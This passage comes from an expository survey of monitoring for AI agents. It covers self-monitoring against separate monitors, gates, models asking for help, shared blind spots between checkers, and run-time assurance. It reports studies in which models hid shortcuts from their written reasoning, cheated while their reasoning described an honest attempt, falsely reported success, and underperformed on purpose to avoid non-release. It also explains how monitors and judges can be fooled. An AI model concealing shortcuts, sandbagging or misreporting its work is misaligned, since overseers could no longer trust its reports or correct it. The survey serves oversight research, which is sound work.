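Training never compared the confidence signal with outcomes, so little in training would have made it accurate, and the agent was not overlooking an accurate warning. The self-model comes closer to being an accurate signal that the agent overlooked, because its predictions improved during training without improving the agent's score.

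In a second design, Xie routed the same signals into the agent's decisions. Low confidence increased exploration, surprise triggered an exchange of information between the parts of the network, and the self-model's predictions went straight to the part that chose the moves. Xie compared the designs in a harder world, where predators alternated between aggressive and passive phases, some food was poisonous and observations were noisy. After 50,000 steps, the average scores were:

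| Agent | Food per death |
|---|---|
| Modules as optional inputs | 0.90 |
| Modules routed into decisions | 1.08 |
| No modules | 1.03 |
| No modules, larger network | 1.18 |

The routed and optional designs differed by 0.62 standard deviations (Cohen's d), just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The routed agent scored higher than the agent with no modules on only 11 of the 20 seeds, and its lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67). The larger plain network had the highest average, but its lead over the routed agent could also be due to chance. After only 10,000 steps, routing brought no gain, scoring 0.84 against 0.87 for optional inputs.

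So there is good evidence that this agent ignored its optional modules and suggestive evidence that placement matters, but no evidence that the agent performed better with self-monitoring than without it. Even the benefit of placement is uncertain, because routing doubled the number of inputs to the part of the network that chose the moves. When Xie routed one signal at a time, the self-model's predictions gave a score of 1.04, confidence 0.96, and surprise 0.94.

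Xie trained both designs, so the experiment compares two places to put the same monitor, not designed monitoring with learned monitoring. Although routing can make decisions depend on a signal, it cannot make the signal informative.

### Advice, trained use and gates

A monitor's output can affect an agent through three kinds of coupling:

- *Advice* enters the agent's inputs, and the agent may ignore it. It works only if the agent can already interpret the advice and tends to act on it.
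- *Trained use* means that training has taught the agent to act on the signal. It requires training tasks in which acting on the signal pays, and a signal that keeps the same meaning afterwards.
- A *gate* is code outside the agent that blocks or redirects an action, whatever the agent would have done. It requires no cooperation from the agent, but it does require a signal good enough to justify the blocking and somewhere for the blocked work to go.

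An agent trained with a signal may not learn to use it, as Xie's optional inputs show. To check, an engineer can change the signal, as Xie did, and measure whether the agent's behaviour changes.

### Do language models act on their own doubts?

Language models use their confidence to some extent, even without special training. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* first measured GPT-4o's confidence in its answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with the option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. Its earlier confidence was a far better predictor of whether it would abstain than the difficulty of the question.

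The study also intervened directly by adding patterns associated with high or low confidence to the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest low-confidence pattern and 7.0% of the time with the strongest high-confidence one. This is much better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be. However, the researchers derived the patterns from trials that differed in how strongly the model preferred its best answer to abstaining, so the patterns may have contained some of the decision as well as the confidence behind it.

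The models only loosely followed instructions about how confident to be before answering. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at any instructed threshold below 80%, but by the study's estimate it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma rarely abstained until the researchers reworded the instruction.

A sensible decision to ask for help also depends on the stakes. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), *Act or Escalate?*, a model predicts a human decision, such as whether a lender will approve a loan, and then either acts on its prediction or passes the case to a person. If the model is right with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of an error. Passing the case on has a fixed labour cost. The model should therefore pass it on when

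p < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If an error is four times as bad as asking for help, an agent should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how likely a prediction was to be correct, but not how bad an error would be compared with asking. They then estimated the probability of a correct prediction at which each model was equally likely to act or ask. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, and model size did not generally predict it. Replacing one model with another may therefore greatly change when an agent asks for help, even if both models receive the same information.

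You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, tested whether models respond to stated costs. Seven open models could answer a question themselves or pay to consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point from either source, so a model would maximise its expected score by asking whenever

confidence < expert's accuracy − cost

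For example, if the expert is right 80% of the time and the penalty for asking is 0.1, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 70%.

All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident, but they barely responded to the expert's stated accuracy or the cost of waiting. When consultation was free and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the request rate should have risen by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 6. At the highest waiting cost, asking always lowered the score, because even a correct expert answer scored −0.5 points and a model's own wrong answer scored 0. The models still asked for help in 21% to 94% of these cases.

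You et al. switched off the models' reasoning mode and read each choice from the first digit of the reply, so the models could not work through the sum. A broader test of 46 models, with varying response formats, suggests that the problem is common but not universal. With the same penalty for asking, 16 models clearly asked for help more than half the time, while 18 showed no clear sign of asking on more than 5% of questions.

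An agent can call a tool it doesn't need or fail to call one it does. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four small models attempt each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed even once. They then gave the models a calculator for arithmetic. The models made one of the two mistakes on 26.5% to 54.0% of the questions. Llama-3.2-3B mostly erred by not calling the calculator when it needed to, while Qwen3-8B mostly erred by calling it unnecessarily, which is a less serious mistake.

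Probes could often predict from the models' internal activity whether a tool was necessary, and most of the mismatches arose between that internal signal and the action. Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing. That description may be too strong, since a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

The distinction between failing to notice a problem and noticing it but doing nothing still matters for anyone trying to fix an agent. Better monitoring helps with the first failure, but the second requires a stronger link between the agent's beliefs and its actions. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), which proposes a test for agents on long-running decision tasks, argues for comparing an agent with an ideal decision-maker that has only the same information. If the ideal decision-maker knows more, the comparison mixes the losses from both failures.

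### When advice helps

The simplest form of advice is to tell a model to check its own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) asked models to review and revise their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. The revisions generally did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

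Showing a model its own scores may not help either. Wang gave 16 models tasks that each combined two skills, and counted how often a model went ahead and failed in a subject where it was known to be weak. The failure rate was 60.0% without the scores and 60.5% with them. It fell only to 51.4% when the prompt also told the model how to act on the scores.

Advice can also make a model's own answers less accurate. You et al. gave three models a table showing their confidence and the expected score from consulting the expert. In one version of the experiment, the accuracy of the models' own answers fell by 6 to 36 percentage points. Unrelated text of the same length reduced accuracy much less.

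Advice works better when it is specific and arrives at the right moment. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience*, added a monitor to agents that answer hard questions by searching for documents. At every step, a fast check measures how much the retrieved documents differ in meaning and how uncertain the agent is, based on its token probabilities. The agent has good reason to be unsure when its sources disagree, so the check compares its uncertainty with what is normal for such evidence:

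expected uncertainty = a × variety of the evidence + b

Sun and colleagues estimated a and b from steps in earlier successful searches. If the agent's actual uncertainty is more than two standard deviations above or below the expected value, a slower check retrieves two similar steps from past successes and two from past failures. A language model uses them to judge whether the agent has made a mistake. If the model finds one, it writes a suggestion that is added to the agent's context for the next step.

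The researchers compared each agent with and without this monitor, and with a simpler critic that reviewed every step. These are the average accuracies over four benchmarks:

| Agent | Alone | With the critic | With the two-part monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 57.0% | 58.6% | 63.2% |
| MiroThinker | 44.5% | 45.2% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.2% | 34.8% | 41.1% |

The two-part monitor increased running time by 3% to 7%, compared with 12% to 22% for the critic, because its slower check ran only after an alarm. MIDCA likewise uses a fast detector to determine when to run a slower diagnosis.

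These useful gains don't come from monitoring alone. On one benchmark, Tongyi-DeepResearch scored 51% by itself, 62% with the full monitor, and 53% with the monitor but without its memory of past searches. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, had helped to build that memory from 500 earlier attempts. The monitor therefore gave the agent lessons it did not otherwise have, and the agent might have done nearly as well if it had received them at the start. The results also don't show how often the agent followed a suggestion, or whether it ignored any bad ones.

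### Training an agent to respond

Soon after Huang and colleagues' negative result, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2024) trained models to correct themselves. A model made two attempts at each problem, and training gave extra reward when the second attempt improved on the first. Without this extra reward, a model can learn to give its best answer first and then barely change it. In mathematics and programming, the trained models' second attempts were more accurate than their first, with no outside feedback at the time of use.

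DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to decide when to ask for help. Before training, it made the right choice between acting and asking in 62% of cases when the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for asking. Stating the penalties in the prompt raised this to only 64%, and letting the model reason at length had no effect by itself. Doing both raised it to 79%.

The researchers then trained the model on worked examples of extracting the stated accuracy from the prompt, calculating the expected cost of acting and comparing it with the cost of asking. The trained model made the right choice almost every time, including on a type of decision it had not been trained on. When the researchers removed the accuracy statement, the model made up a figure and chose correctly about 84% of the time. The training had taught it to use a signal but not to produce one. If the signal's source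 failed, this agent would invent a number instead of reporting that it was missing.

You et al. trained three models with three different methods and measured regret, the expected points lost compared with the best choice. On new questions with costs within the training range, regret fell by 59% to 87%, but the models became less consistent. When the researchers changed the expert's accuracy and the cost by the same amount, the expected score from asking stayed the same, so the models' choices should have too. Inconsistency in these cases rose from 0.05–0.10 to 0.11–0.31. At costs above the training range, regret fell for two of the models and rose for the third. These results suggest that an agent's average score can improve before it has learned the rule its trainers intended.

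### Gates the agent cannot pass

In Wang's last condition, a separate routing system, rather than the model, decided which tasks to send to an outside helper. It sent those in the model's weak subjects, and the failure rate fell from 60.0% to 14.3%. Much of this fall comes from how Wang counts failures, because a task sent to the helper cannot count as the model's failure, even if the helper gets it wrong.

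The share of tasks completed correctly, whether by the model or the helper, is a better measure. It rose from 37.3% to 47.5% with a helper who was right only about half the time. With a helper who was right 80% of the time, the gain would have been about 25 percentage points instead of 10. The model would have succeeded on 39% of the tasks that the gate handed to the helper. A gate can therefore improve the whole system even when many of its interventions are unnecessary, but the benefit depends heavily on how often the helper is right.

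You et al. isolated the effect of the decision more cleanly. Eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions or requested an answer from a larger model. The researchers kept both answers to every question and used an external rule to choose between them by comparing expected scores. The rule's choices scored 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices between the same answers.

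The rule worked just as well with a single accuracy figure for each model, measured beforehand, as with the model's confidence in each answer. So its advantage came from weighing the costs correctly, not from self-monitoring. Wang's gate also relied on past accuracy in each subject rather than on the model's performance at the time. Neither result shows that a gate can detect an unusual failure in a subject where the agent normally does well, which requires a signal about the particular attempt.

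A monitor can also limit how quickly an agent learns. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that keeps a trust level between 0 and 1 for the agent's learning, based on the agent's errors in predicting its rewards. Trust falls by 0.05 when those errors vary more than they recently have and rises by 0.02 when they vary less. Low trust reduces the learning rate, so the agent changes its behaviour more slowly until its errors vary less. The agent can't bypass the controller, which sets the size of every update, but the controller doesn't directly restrict the agent's actions.

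Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot whose reward signal was corrupted at random half the time. The average final score was 61.6 with the controller, 29.5 with an adaptive learning rate and −6.3 for the basic agent. When trust could fall but never recover, the score was −43.9, the worst of all. An agent that permanently loses trust in its learning may stop improving while its behaviour is still bad.

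These results come from only five runs per method, and scores varied very widely between runs. In another comparison under constant noise, the agent scored 127.4 without the controller and 88.5 with it. When the noise increased during training, the averages were close, at 18.6 and 21.4, but the worst run scored much higher with the controller. The method may protect against collapse while somewhat lowering ordinary performance, but five runs are too few to be sure.

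The reason for the slow recovery is also unclear. Equal steps of 0.03 up and down scored only 29.6, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to trust getting stuck at a low level. But with equal steps, trust holds steady if stability improves in half the updates. With steps of 0.02 up and 0.05 down, stability has to improve in five out of seven, so the unequal steps should make trust more likely to get stuck.

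### When an agent should be free to ignore its monitor

A gate acts on false alarms as well as true ones. Anderson and colleagues' condition for a worthwhile monitor, D × V > F × I, assumes that the agent responds to every alarm, which is how a gate works. An agent that receives advice may respond to a share t of the true alarms and a share f of the false ones. The net benefit is then:

t × D × V − f × F × I

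In the earlier hypothetical case, a monitor made 80 true detections worth 10 units each and raised 198 false alarms that cost 5 units each. The results for different couplings would be:

| Response to alarms | Benefit from true alarms | Cost of false alarms | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: the agent stops every time | 800 | 990 | −190 |
| Advice: it heeds half of all alarms | 400 | 495 | −95 |
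| Advice: it heeds 70% of true and 20% of false alarms | 560 | 198 | +362 |

Letting the agent ignore the monitor helps here only if the agent can tell true alarms from false ones. This is a form of self-assessment, and models are often poor at it. An agent that heeds alarms at random only weakens the monitor's effect, whether good or bad.

The gate becomes the better option when missing a failure does much more harm. If each true detection is worth 100 units instead of 10, the gate gains 8,000 − 990 = 7,010 units, while the agent that filters its alarms well gains 5,600 − 198 = 5,402. The filtering agent now loses more by ignoring 30% of the true alarms than it gains by avoiding most of the false ones. An agent that searches for documents can reasonably ignore alarms it judges false, but an agent about to delete a database should have to stop whenever its monitor raises one.

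## Does a monitor stay accurate when it shares the agent's errors or its rewards?

A gate can stop an agent from deleting a database only if the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor may stay silent because it makes the same mistake as the agent, or because training rewarded it for staying silent. A model that judges itself is most prone to both problems, but separate monitors can have them too.

### The same mistake twice

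Suppose an agent fails on 100 of every 1,000 tasks. A separate monitor misses 20 of these failures. If the agent checks its own work, it misses 60, because it has the same blind spots as when it did the work. Neither check raises false alarms.

| | Separate monitor | Self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 tasks | 100 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 40 |
| Errors undetected | 20 (2% of tasks) | 60 (6% of tasks) |
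| Share of approved work that is wrong | 2.2% | 6.3% |

The undetected errors also matter if engineers use the alarms to improve the agent. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that correcting the errors a fixed monitor catches will leave the others in place, unless the agent generalises from the corrections. In the example, an agent that learned from every caught error would still fail on 20 tasks per 1,000 with the separate monitor and 60 with self-monitoring, but an operator would see no further alarms in either case.

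### How often models share mistakes

The three-fifths figure is invented, but models do tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models tested on questions with more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

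Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. But one model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. So a monitor may make the same mistakes as the agent even if it comes from another company.

A monitor can check an agent by answering each question itself and raising an alarm if the two answers differ. If the monitor is wrong on half the questions the agent gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the agent on 60% of those, it misses 30% of the agent's errors. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would miss 17%.

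Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even across developers. This doesn't mean that better models make worse monitors, because they also make fewer errors to share. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models as checkers on nine sets of problems. They measured the benefit of a checker as

gain = share of approved answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

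In the invented example, the gain is 7.8 percentage points (97.8% − 90%) with the separate monitor and 3.8 with self-monitoring. In the experiments, models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from a checker in the same model family, and most from one in a different family. Training models to reason made them better at checking other families' answers but more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

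Part of the reason may be that reasoning models already check their work as they go, which leaves fewer errors that a second check by the same model can catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for two older families. A small gain from a separate round of self-checking is therefore weak evidence against self-monitoring in general.

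*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of shared blind spots. The researchers asked six small open models questions about medical images, then had each model check its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model also checked the other models' wrong answers, with the source hidden. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the researchers found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the checker had produced it. At those odds, a checker that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

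A preference for their own answers would not fully explain this, because the models gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time when they answered again without seeing their earlier wrong answer. Repeated checking did not help much. When the models revised their answers over five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong and approved, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct.

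A panel of judges is the obvious remedy, but shared errors limit its value. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. A standard formula converts n judges with an average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The result stays below 1/ρ (about 4.8) however many judges join the panel, unless the new judges make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different companies.

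Some of the shared error these studies measure may come from faulty human labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge, but it lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause. If a human label is wrong, two judges that are both right will be counted as sharing an error.

### Better evidence for the same model

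A model can catch some of its own errors if the check gives it something it lacked when it answered. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a checker with the same weights can compare several attempts and test one claim at a time by looking up a source or redoing a calculation. Shared blind spots remain if the checker doesn't examine the relevant claim or the available evidence can't settle it.

Jin and colleagues tested a focused check of this kind. When a model's answer differed from its fresh attempt, the model turned the disagreement into a specific question about the image. It then examined the image with both answers hidden, and a fixed rule kept or rejected the original answer based on what the model observed. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. Overall, the check was a clear improvement, correcting 2,809 verdicts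 and making 1,064 wrong.

Lu and colleagues found that checking was more useful for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual recall. A model can check a completed Sudoku against the rules, but to check a date it needs the same knowledge it used to state the date.

A rule-based monitor doesn't rely on a language model's memory, but it may rely on the same sensors as its host. While Sandstorm's wheels spun on the gravel berm, a monitor that measured forward progress by wheel rotation would have registered normal driving. One that used satellite positioning could have detected the problem, even as part of the same program. A monitor therefore needs independent evidence to catch such errors, even if it runs in a separate module.

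### When training penalises the evidence

Training can make a monitor less accurate even if the monitor starts with good evidence. Many operators monitor a language model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or earning the reward without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

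*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to those features. Then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which the reasoning left 11 unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, of which it left 46 unmentioned. Someone who relied on the reasoning to find shortcuts would have missed about four times as many at the end as at the start, while someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving.

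This small run did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout training, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the result to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A model's reasoning may become misleading even if the penalty for shortcuts leaves it out. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models on tasks they could cheat on. When the training included a general penalty for drifting away from the starting model's behaviour, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt. The penalty may have discouraged writing about cheating because the starting model rarely did so.

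### When training ignores honesty

Training can also change how honest a model is without penalising honesty. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining four numbers to reach a target. They began with a version that had learned to admit when its solution failed. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions, without rewarding or penalising admissions of failure.

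The researchers repeated this training 20 times with different random seeds. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they reported varied more widely, from 26% to 90%. On average, they reported 63% of their failures, compared with 68% before the training, and the rate rose in ten runs and fell in ten. The training therefore had no consistent effect on how often the models reported failure, which depended largely on the random seed. The models also falsely reported success in 9% to 28% of their failures.

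Feng and colleagues found that tiny rounding differences could change the outcome. They kept the seed and data the same and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding. Admission rates ranged from 19% to 85% across six groupings. Repeating a run with the same grouping gave identical results.

Another experiment suggests that this has little to do with failure itself, and that behaviour can drift when training specifies it only loosely. The researchers taught models to say "Thanks for the question" but gave no rule for when to say it. After reinforcement learning, some models never used the phrase and others used it up to 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to say it, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

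To make admissions more consistent, Feng and colleagues penalised drift from the starting model, but only on properly formatted answers that were wrong. The penalty greatly narrowed the spread. It lowered puzzle performance in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and slightly raised it in a 7-billion-parameter one. A similar penalty made reasoning less faithful in the experiments on cheating, so the effect probably depends on how the starting model behaves. In Feng and colleagues' work, the starting model already admitted most of its failures.

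Larger models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, also varied widely in how often they admitted failure, although their problem-solving varied more as well. Operators should therefore test each trained version of an agent for honesty, even if it scores the same on the task as a version they have already tested.

### A separate reward for admitting failure

Engineers can reward honesty directly instead of using penalties, which may encourage concealment, or leaving honesty to chance. Calibration rewards do this, but they are added to the reward for the answer, so an agent may get a higher total reward by failing on purpose if the calibration reward is badly weighted. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that keeps the two rewards separate.

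After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report on that answer. OpenAI calls this report a confession. It lists the instructions and limits the answer should have followed, whether the answer followed each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgements. During training, a separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and then admits to it keeps any reward it gained by cheating and also gets a reward for honesty.

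OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to make it cheat, break instructions or make up facts. On average, the probability that the model misbehaved and then did not confess was 4.4%. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, like the 2% and 6% in the invented example, so the share of misbehaviour that went unreported depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be one tenth if the model misbehaved in 44% of cases and two fifths if it misbehaved in 11%.

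A model could also try to deceive the judge of its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that confessing honestly usually gets more reward because it is easier. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Reinforcement learning then favours the trick. When the model has to confess, it can point to the trick, which the judge can easily verify. Even if a false denial would also work half the time, an honest confession gets more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

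An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this argument. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge, which was bad at counting, often accepted them. During training, the judge became worse at detecting such failures in the answers. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

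The argument assumes that a lie is less likely than an honest confession to convince the judge. If a false denial convinced the judge 95% of the time and an honest confession 90%, training would favour the lie. This could happen with a well-hidden shortcut, because a judge that can't find the problem in the answer may also believe a report that denies it. OpenAI's results cover misbehaviour that the researchers knew how to provoke and recognise, so those results leave this case largely untested.

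Almost all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its own mistake. A separate reward therefore addresses the incentive to conceal mistakes, but not errors that the agent and monitor share, such as a false date that both treat as correct.

In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that it had broken a specific requirement than that it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it already rarely accused itself falsely.

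Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its release and so had a reason to do badly on purpose. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not say why. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline. The motive matters to an operator, however, because a model that can't do a task needs a different remedy from one that chooses to fail it.

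Confessions also have a fixed structure, so they may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. Written reasoning can reveal such problems, and in many of the tests a monitor did better with the reasoning than with the confession. But confessions worked even when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer, so they would be useful if written reasoning became harder to read.

The method detects cheating but does not discourage it. If engineers used confessions to reduce the reward for bad answers, confessing honestly would lower the model's reward, and training would again favour concealment, as in Google's accident. Engineers can safely use confessions to find and repair the tests that the model is exploiting. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

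Training a model to confess also changes the weights it uses for its ordinary work, which could affect its performance. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by placing the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched on only when the model reports. Training or removing the adapter therefore cannot change the agent's ordinary behaviour. But the reporter still relies on the rest of the model's weights, so it probably shares many of the model's blind spots.

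### Watching a separate monitor

The judge that miscounted words was a separate model, and training did not change it. Its accuracy fell because the agent learned to produce answers that the judge scored incorrectly. The same could happen to a rule-based monitor or a probe if its output affected the agent's reward. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the monitor out of training. Some risk remains if they train several versions of an agent and release the one that sets off the fewest alarms, because they may be selecting the version whose errors the monitor misses.

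A separate monitor can also fail, so it needs monitoring too. In 2002 and 2003, Kennedy and Sloman addressed this by having two meta-levels monitor each other. Their system restored damaged rules from a backup. They also wanted to prevent the object level from influencing the monitoring record, so that a fault in the agent could not alter the evidence of that fault. Written reasoning lacks this protection because the same model produces both the reasoning and the answer, and training can change both.

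Mutual monitoring also had a gap, because a meta-level that became anomalous could not detect the repairs that the other one made. The two could then give an operator conflicting reports of the same repair, and the operator would need evidence independent of both to know which to trust.

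## What can an operator inspect, adjust and enforce?

An operator who gets conflicting reports from two monitors has to find out what each one reacts to, correct the one that is wrong, and be able to stop the agent in the meantime. How easy this is depends on each monitor's design. The last design in the table combines a learned signal, such as a probe's score or the model's stated confidence, with a fixed rule in the code around the model that takes the signal as input.

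| Design | Can people read its criteria? | Can they change a threshold without retraining? | Can it stop an action? | Must they validate it again when the model changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed separate monitor | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it works as a gate | Its usefulness, yes; a guarantee that holds for any model, no |
| Separately trained monitor | No | Yes, if it gives a score | Only through added code | Yes, and a probe usually needs retraining |
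| Learned self-monitoring | No | Only loosely, through the prompt | Only if the model itself decides to stop | Yes |
| Learned signal with an outside rule | The rule, but not the signal | Yes | Yes | Yes, including the threshold |

If a monitor checks only that a robot reaches location X within ten seconds, anyone who reads this expectation can tell that the monitor won't flag a robot that arrives in nine seconds with a damaged wheel. The effect of changing ten seconds to twenty is equally clear. An operator can change the threshold on a probe's score just as easily, but has to run tests to find out which cases the change affects. A model's own threshold for asking for help is harder to change, because models only loosely follow instructions about when to ask, and training can create a preference that only more training will change.

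People or outside software can interrupt an agent that has not detected a problem, as officials did with Caltech's vehicle. A monitor helps by alerting them in time to intervene.

Combining a learned signal with an outside rule gives the operator most of what a designed monitor offers, but replacing the model can stop the rule from working even if nobody edits it. Suppose the rule blocks every deletion for which the agent's stated confidence is below 90%, and this stops most of the mistaken deletions. If the stated confidence after a model change is 95% for nearly every deletion, the same rule will block almost none of them.

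### A backup that takes over

Run-time assurance is the established form of the designed separate monitor in aviation and robotics. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how one such automatic system saved a student pilot in May 2016. The pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up.

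The main controller here was a person, but it could also be a neural network. The main controller proposes an action, and a monitor checks whether that action would keep the system safe. The monitor lets safe actions through unchanged. If an action is unsafe, the monitor either hands control to a simpler backup controller or changes the action as little as it can to make it safe. The design that switches to a backup is called the Simplex architecture. Its backup only has to keep the system safe, not complete the mission well, so engineers can verify it far more thoroughly than the main controller.

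The Metacognitive Loop responds after something has violated an expectation, which is too late for an aircraft that expects not to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish states in which the system has not yet broken a safety rule from states in which the backup can still prevent it from ever doing so. A car heading for a wall at speed v, with maximum braking a, can stop in time only if its distance d from the wall satisfies

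d ≥ v² ÷ 2a

A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop. At 50 metres from an obstacle, it has not yet hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor has to start braking while the distance is still more than 56 metres, to allow for its own reaction time.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, state the assumptions behind the guarantee:

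- Whenever the check approves an action, the action really is safe.
- The system starts in a safe state, and from every safe state the backup has an action that leads to another one.
- The system stays within the conditions for which its engineers established the other two assumptions.

If the main controller's action goes ahead, it has passed the check and is therefore safe. If it fails the check, the backup acts, and its action is safe by assumption. This proof holds however complicated or bad the main controller is, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the safety verification. This is the strongest case for a separate monitor, and learned self-monitoring offers nothing comparable. Hobbs and colleagues still want engineers to have some confidence in the main controller.

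The guarantee depends on its assumptions. Someone has to specify which states are safe, model how the system moves between them, and find a backup action that works from each. For example, a car can usually stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in a safe place, and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. If the real system differs significantly from the model, the guarantee no longer holds.

The monitor also has to detect the danger. Bansal and colleagues build on an earlier system for driverless cars, Perception Simplex, which uses a conventional algorithm to find obstacles in laser measurements. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

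y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of 0.01 for k and 0.2 metres for b, an obstacle 56 metres away has to be at least 0.76 metres tall. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a half-metre box in the path of a car travelling at 30 metres per second. At 15 metres per second, the car needs only 14 metres to stop, and the guarantee covers anything taller than 0.34 metres. An operator can work out this gap in advance and lower the speed limit to close it. With a learned monitor, engineers would have to find the gap by testing.

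Perception Simplex detects obstacles but does not identify them, and its only response is a full stop. This can make the car much less useful even when the main controller has made no mistake. Its guarantee also covers only the dangers someone has specified. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most work of this kind focuses on requirements such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A vehicle could meet all of these requirements and still use up its budget before reaching its checkpoints. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) similarly argues that monitors for learned systems come from separate research communities that each cover only part of the risk.

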